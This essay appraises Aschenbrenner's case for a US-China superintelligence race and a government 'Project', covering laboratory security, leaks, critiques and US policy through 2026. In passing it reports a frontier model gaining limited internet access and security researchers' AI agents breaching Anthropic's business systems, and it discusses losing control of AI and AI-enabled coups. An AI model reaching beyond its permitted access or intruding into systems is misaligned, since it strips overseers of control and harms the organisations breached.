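Patel's answer has also become weaker because Jared Kaplan's account of how Anthropic trained its 2026 models suggests that good algorithms can replace a great many chips. If so, inspectors would need to find any 100 GW cluster and also know what people were running on much smaller ones. Aschenbrenner's worry about breakout is reasonable, but it depends on the claim that a lead of a few months would be decisive. If the winner needed years to build robots and weapons, the other side would have time to notice and respond.

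### The offer to China

His alternative is to win first and negotiate afterwards. The United States and its allies would secure their secrets, build the largest clusters at home and get about two years ahead. They could then use six months of that lead to make their systems safe. Once both sides could see who would win, America would offer not to interfere in Chinese affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if China accepted limits on weapons and a fixed ratio of computing power. He told Patel, apparently meaning it literally, that China would get "your slice of the galaxy".

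He compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. The history fits his plan badly. Eisenhower announced the programme in December 1953, four years after the Soviet Union's first atomic test, and both superpowers supported the non-proliferation treaty of 1968. The United States was persuading weaker countries to do without the bomb, and it never persuaded its main rival to accept permanent inferiority. In 1946, when only America had the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused.

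China would also have to trust a promise that the United States could break without consequences. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), described this as a commitment problem, in which a declining state may prefer to fight now if a rising one cannot commit to behaving well later. When Patel brought up the promise's credibility, Aschenbrenner answered, "You'll have AIs to help you enforce stuff." That might work if both sides could inspect and trust the AIs, but it assumes that such systems can be controlled. It also doesn't address the years before the deal, when China would be watching the American lead grow.

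### The charge that the essays create the race

Gideon Futerman, an AI safety researcher, published a long critique soon after the essays appeared. He argues that Aschenbrenner is helping to bring about the dangerous world he says he is only describing. Futerman draws on securitisation theory, a school of international relations that studies how an issue becomes a matter of security when someone with authority presents it as a threat to survival and the audience accepts that it justifies extraordinary measures. He gives the example of a power station whose pollution kills ten people a year across the border. Nobody would expect the neighbouring country to bomb the power station, but many would expect it to bomb a missile launch site if a missile killed five people.

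Futerman relies especially on a 2023 doctoral thesis by Nathan Sears on how great powers responded to threats to humanity, including nuclear weapons and climate change. Sears found that they usually failed when they treated the issue as one of national survival and did better when they saw a common danger, as with the hole in the ozone layer. Futerman counts 31 uses of "national security" in the essays and six of "humanity", and concludes that Aschenbrenner chose the framing with the worse record.

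The word count is weak evidence, because Aschenbrenner writes at length about self-destruction and about losing control of AI. The direction of cause in Sears's cases is also unclear, since countries that already distrust each other are more likely both to call a technology a national threat and to fail at cooperation. Futerman thought that avoiding the national-security framing would delay AGI, because it might cost so much that only a government effort could pay for it. That claim looks much weaker now that private companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars without a government effort.

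Futerman's point about what governments do once they believe they are in a race is much harder to answer. The Manhattan Project carried on after the German bomb project had failed. In the late 1950s American officials feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist. Aschenbrenner's plan requires the government to believe that national survival depends on speed, and later to recognise that it is safely ahead and slow down for six months. Futerman doubts that officials could make that switch, and Aschenbrenner says little about how they would.

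### Two arguments from his own premises

Corin Katzke and Futerman took the criticism further in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know it. These beliefs make racing attractive. But if China shares them, it will see an American project as a threat to its existence and may go to war to stop it. Racing also leaves less time to make sure the AI stays under control. And if America wins, a few people will hold power that no court or legislature can check. Aschenbrenner makes this last point about dictators, whose robot armies would never rebel, and Katzke and Futerman extend it to democracies.

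They conclude that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. The table ranks the outcomes for one country from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Game and choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: hold back | 3 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: race | 4 | 2 |
| Trust dilemma: hold back | 4 | 1 |
| Trust dilemma: race | 3 | 2 |

Racing is the better choice in a prisoner's dilemma whatever the rival does, but in a trust dilemma it is better only if the rival races too. If the ranks in the trust dilemma are treated as payoffs and *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back has an expected payoff of 1 + 3*p* and racing has one of 2 + *p*, so holding back is better if *p* is above one half.

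Aschenbrenner disagrees with Katzke and Futerman about what happens to a country that races alone. He thinks it probably wins, and that with enough of a lead it can make its AI safe. They think it probably provokes a war or loses control of its AI. They make a good case that his premises imply more danger than he allows for, but they do not resolve his worry about breakout, because even in a trust dilemma a country needs a way to check that its rival is holding back.

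In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that rivals would sabotage any country's bid for dominance, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and escalating, if necessary, to missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. On this view, an American crash project in the desert would be easy to spot, and China would have a strong reason to disable it.

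Aschenbrenner also writes that both sides will want to disable each other's clusters, and he told Patel that America should be preparing a "Stuxnet" for the Chinese project, after the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. But he treats sabotage as a danger that a big enough lead would overcome, while Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that the lead itself provokes it. They seem right about the motive, but the standoff they describe is less reliable than the nuclear one, because a country can copy a model to a second site and nobody has agreed how much progress would justify an attack.

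### Would governments have noticed anyway?

Aschenbrenner's best reply to all three critiques is that silence would not have prevented a race. China's government announced in 2017, seven years before he published, that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones, and its founder soon attended a meeting with the Chinese premier. Governments could see the models, the chip orders and the revenue for themselves. But a government can want to lead in AI without believing that superintelligence will decide who rules the world, and Aschenbrenner was spreading that belief.

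He would add that early notice leaves time for safety, and that a close race is the worst case. With a lead of two months, he writes, America would have no margin, while two years would let it slow down when it needed to. This is a strong argument for having a lead but a weaker one for warning the government, because a warning that both governments hear may speed them both up without changing the gap between them. His plan works only if the warning helps the United States more than it helps China.

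### The talks of 2026

By late 2026 the US and Chinese governments were treating AI as a matter of national power, but they were also discussing it with each other. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). In November Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks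 included that agreement, Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026).

Rivals can still cooperate, which counts against the bleakest reading of Futerman's argument. But Aschenbrenner's theory allows for these agreements. A channel for reporting incidents is like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which helped both sides avoid accidents without requiring either to give up any missiles. Neither side would gain a three-month lead by breaking such an agreement. Aschenbrenner was sceptical of a more demanding deal, in which two nearly equal rivals agree to slow down, and neither summit produced one.

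## Laboratory security, The Project and what Washington did

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to be about two years ahead of China when superintelligence arrives. That is impossible if China can copy American work as fast as the laboratories produce it. He therefore writes in Situational Awareness that security alone is reason enough for a government project.

### Weights and secrets

A spy could steal a model by copying the file that holds its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Aschenbrenner was not very worried about China stealing GPT-4, because the weights are little use without the recipe for building something better. He most feared the theft of the first model that can do AI research by itself. China could use it to start its own intelligence explosion, even if its laboratories had been far behind.

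The thief would still need chips to run the model. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, note that if both countries had the same model, the one with more computing power could get better results from it. Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a company that advises the US government on AI risks.

A spy could also steal algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that get more capability from the same computing power. At the trend rate of algorithmic progress, a two-year lead in methods would be equivalent to a cluster ten times larger, and a four-year lead to one a hundred times larger. Aschenbrenner guessed that US export controls on chips made computing about three times as expensive for China, which is equivalent to roughly one year of algorithmic progress.

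Aschenbrenner considered protecting the secrets urgent in 2024 because he thought the laboratories were already inventing the way past the data wall. The most likely route was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a problem. Without a way past the wall, he argued, China would be stuck however many chips it had. Thousands of barely vetted employees knew the most important secrets.

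He wanted laboratories to start by matching the security of quantitative trading firms, whose best ideas could also leak in an hour's conversation but mostly don't. Once Chinese intelligence made AI its top priority, they would need to go much further:

- Researchers would need security clearances, accept constant monitoring and work in the sealed rooms that officials use for classified material.
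- Clusters would have no connection to outside networks, and guards would protect them like military bases.
- No employee could run code without a colleague's approval.

Aschenbrenner thought private companies could meet the security standard of trading firms but not provide the rest of the security he wanted, because only the government can vet people that thoroughly or imprison them for leaking. He expected companies to object that security would slow them down, and answered that the country would be better off moving at 90% of the speed and keeping its secrets than moving at full speed and having them all stolen.

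Aschenbrenner wanted the same isolation for the clusters that run finished models, but companies pay for their chips by selling access to those models over the internet. A laboratory can therefore isolate only the models it keeps for its own research.

### Did the breakthroughs leak?

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that American laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to the Chinese state within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. There is some public evidence on whether he was right, but it can't settle the question because a successful theft may never be discovered.

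The best-documented theft of AI technology is one Aschenbrenner cited. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied confidential files into Apple Notes on a work laptop, converted them to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors described the theft as benefiting the People's Republic of China, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*.

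In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge upheld the trade secret counts. In the ruling, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The US government still treated the case as a national matter. In October it sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to Hess (2026), *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft tied to ex-Google engineer*. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

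The case supports Aschenbrenner's claim that stealing from a laboratory was easy, especially as he thought Google probably had the best security of any of them. It does not confirm his forecast, because Ding began in 2022, two years before the essays, and took valuable information about chips and the software that runs Google's data centres rather than model weights or a way past the data wall.

An incident in October 2026 suggests that the laboratories were still vulnerable. The authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, and the engineer pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors cited ties to Saudi Arabia, not China, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, TechSpot reported in *OpenAI employee arrested...* (October 2026). This is only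 partly reassuring, because a hidden microphone would pick up secrets rather than weights.

The same month, researchers at the security startup Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. The agents reached salary records and internal messages, eSecurity Planet reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (October 2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said that no weights or source code were exposed and that Cathedral overstated the risk. Aschenbrenner had complained in 2024 that laboratories kept sensitive material on outside software that was easy to hack.

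OpenAI has moved towards the isolation Aschenbrenner recommended, though its aim was to contain a model rather than to stop spies. He had argued that isolation would help with both. In September 2026 the company paused work on its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

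### Theft or independent discovery?

China did get past the data wall. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1 on many benchmarks. As of December 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese and only months behind the leading American systems.

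Some of this progress clearly did not require theft. DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1 in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI showed o1. Harris and Harris credit three other techniques with making DeepSeek's V3 model more than ten times as efficient, and DeepSeek had published two of them before Aschenbrenner's essays appeared. Companies can also hire people who know the secrets. Aschenbrenner had heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed almost everyone named on Google's Gemini paper offering senior jobs.

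Another route is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Distillation doesn't require Claude's weights or Anthropic's secrets, and isolating the research clusters would not stop it, because the answers come from a product Anthropic sells.

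In 2024, Patel had already asked why Chinese researchers could not discover the next method themselves if it was simple enough to write on a napkin, and pointed out that inventors often reach the same idea at about the same time. Aschenbrenner replied that wartime Germany had missed graphite as a reactor moderator, and that even a lead of six months to a year would make a huge difference.

On reinforcement learning, the evidence favours Patel. Keeping the method secret gave OpenAI a lead of months, whereas Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to lead by years if they could keep their secrets. If Chinese models are now six months behind, the gap at his trend rate is a factor of about three in effective compute, including any difference in chips. He had hoped that secrecy would protect a factor of 10 to 100.

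Aschenbrenner was right that China would stay close. He could attribute this to leaked secrets, but nobody has shown publicly that theft was the main reason. A former defence official told Harris and Harris that China had almost certainly penetrated all the leading laboratories, and they recommend assuming that it knows every algorithmic secret. But they identify no stolen breakthrough and say they have no specific information about which Chinese companies received the secrets.

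### What The Project would look like

Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, as officials saw AI hack critical systems or help novices make bioweapons, or discovered that China had infiltrated the laboratories. He expected the government to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power.

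He envisioned a joint venture between AI companies, cloud providers and the government, perhaps under defence contracts like those of Boeing and Lockheed Martin. The laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily. He suggested that the Senate confirm the key officials, because during the Second World War even the vice president had not known about the Manhattan Project. Once the dangerous period was over, companies would sell civilian versions of the technology, as Boeing used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner.

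Aschenbrenner proposed two sets of agreements with other countries. Under the first, an inner alliance of democracies would build superintelligence together. It would include Britain because of DeepMind, and Japan and South Korea because of their role in making chips. Under the second, a wider group of countries, which could include dictatorships, would be offered a share of the benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects, as he also proposed for China.

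Aschenbrenner's model for the inner alliance is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it without each other's consent. He told Patel that allies would provide a check on American power. The precedent is discouraging, because in 1946 Congress, unaware of the secret agreement, passed a law that cut Britain off from American nuclear research, and Britain had to build its own bomb.

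### A chief executive or a president?

Aschenbrenner's other main argument for The Project is that private companies should not control superintelligence. He thinks that only two or three companies will be able to afford to build it, and that a chief executive who controlled it might be able to overthrow the government. He writes that "the radical proposal is not The Project" but trusting private chief executives with military power.

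He calls this a Burkean argument, after Edmund Burke, the 18th-century defender of long-established institutions. American courts, elections and laws have restrained the armed forces for more than 200 years. But he says the special governance of the AI laboratories collapsed the first time anyone tested it. He does not name the occasion, but OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within five days.

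Patel objected that a president could abuse the same power. He thought Donald Trump was the likeliest winner of the 2024 election and said he would worry as much about Trump controlling superintelligence as about a chief executive controlling it. He also asked what the point was of beating an authoritarian state by putting the most important technology under top-down control. Aschenbrenner answered that Congress, the courts and allied governments would have a say, and that a private company has no comparable checks.

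This answer relies on people who can refuse orders. Aschenbrenner cites generals who would not obey an unlawful command. But he also says that a chief executive could stage a coup without any employees' help, because AI would have replaced most of them. A president with an army of robots could do the same. He told Patel that developers should train the AIs to follow the constitution. That could work, but only if developers can control superintelligence and nobody in charge can secretly change its instructions.

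Patel also argued that nationalisation is hard to reverse, so the government should wait until it knows how fast AI is moving. He preferred that several companies compete, that the government help them with security, and that a company talk to the national security adviser before training its next model. Aschenbrenner said he did not expect the government to nationalise anything until the danger was obvious, and that it would probably act too late. That addresses Patel's concern about acting too early, but Aschenbrenner also wanted the government to step in a couple of years before the intelligence explosion, when the evidence would be less clear.

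They also disagreed about whether merging rival laboratories would slow them down. Patel pointed out that each has its own teams, software and way of training models. Aschenbrenner replied that Google had merged its two AI laboratories, Brain and DeepMind, with some mess but no lasting harm. Patel noted that those already belonged to one company. He added that private firms had led the only successful part of the American response to Covid. Aschenbrenner agreed that The Project should resemble Operation Warp Speed, in which the government paid companies to develop vaccines. By the end Patel said he was "somewhat on the way there", but only for a world in which AI research can automate itself.

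### How a project could fail

Harris and Harris spent a year investigating how a government project could work. They interviewed more than 100 people, including laboratory researchers, intelligence officers and former special forces soldiers. Many of their sources are anonymous, and they redacted much of the detail, so outsiders cannot check some of their most alarming claims.

Former special forces soldiers inspected a data centre worth about $2 billion. One described an attack, costing less than $20,000, that could destroy a key component. The centre's head of security estimated that repairs would take at least six months. The cheapest versions of the attack were easy to prevent, but nobody had thought to do so.

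Other weaknesses would take longer to fix. American data centres depend on Chinese electrical equipment, and one Taiwanese company makes about 70% of the small control chips that monitor servers. A spy could use those chips to get into the servers. Replacing such suppliers would take years. A senior researcher at one laboratory also said that well over half of its researchers were born abroad, so strict vetting could exclude some of the people the project most needed.

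Harris and Harris share Patel's worry about who would be in charge. They warn that a political appointee running the project could end up with more power than any leader in history, and they want several officials to approve major decisions. They suggest that the Department of Energy, which runs the national nuclear laboratories, supervise the project while companies do the daily work. Most of the government specialists they interviewed doubted that officials could run frontier AI research themselves.

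Harris and Harris also doubt that the government could pay for everything. The largest cloud companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, nearly a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget. Harris and Harris would let private investors keep funding the models in return for a share of the profits, while the government paid for security and oversight. This is close to Aschenbrenner's joint venture, but it would also give investors a reason to resist any delay for safety.

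### What Washington did

Official Washington came closest to endorsing The Project in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI. The commission proposed long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, much as Aschenbrenner had imagined. Congress has not created the programme.

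The essays may well have influenced this recommendation, which came five months later. They had reached people close to power, since Ivanka Trump had recommended them publicly in September. Harris and Harris say that Aschenbrenner brought the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence into the mainstream. But they also say that people in Silicon Valley had discussed it for years and that, before he published, laboratory employees had urged them to recommend nationalisation, so he probably made an existing idea respectable.

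In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an executive order that compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The order directed the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers and scientific data so that AI could speed up research in fields such as energy and biotechnology. The mission uses AI for science and does not try to build superintelligence, and the AI companies that take part remain separate competitors. The comparison with the Manhattan Project echoes the essays, but the department's laboratories had published plans for using AI in science in 2023, before the essays appeared.

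Changes to export controls have mostly gone against Aschenbrenner's advice. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, before he wrote the essays. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the first controls on exporting model weights, which suited his concerns, but Reuters had reported in May 2024, a month before the essays, that officials were already considering such a rule. The Trump administration withdrew it before companies had to comply, and in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. The administration probably would not have agreed to this if it believed that superintelligence would decide military power within a few years.

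The withdrawn rule also would not have covered most of Anthropic's 2026 models, because it applied only to closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations and most of Anthropic's used fewer.

The Pentagon has become a customer of the AI companies, as Aschenbrenner predicted. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Early in 2026 it demanded that Anthropic let the armed forces use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. In February Trump instead ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk.

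Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. But in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation.

The Pentagon's position that a company should not decide how the armed forces use AI resembled Aschenbrenner's argument about the chain of command. The dispute made Patel's fear more concrete, because one of the uses at issue was surveillance of citizens. But the dispute grew out of the terms of a contract and can be explained without the essays. The government also tried to do without one of the leading laboratories, whereas The Project would have brought them all together.

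Aschenbrenner's deadline for The Project has not passed, since he allowed until 2028 and expected the government to be late, but waiting until then could defeat the project's purpose. Harris and Harris wrote in April 2025 that builders might have to start on a secure data centre within months. Several teams studying whether engineers could bring existing centres up to that standard had tentatively concluded that they could not. A project that began in 2028 would have to build new centres or develop superintelligence in the kind that Aschenbrenner thinks China could steal from.
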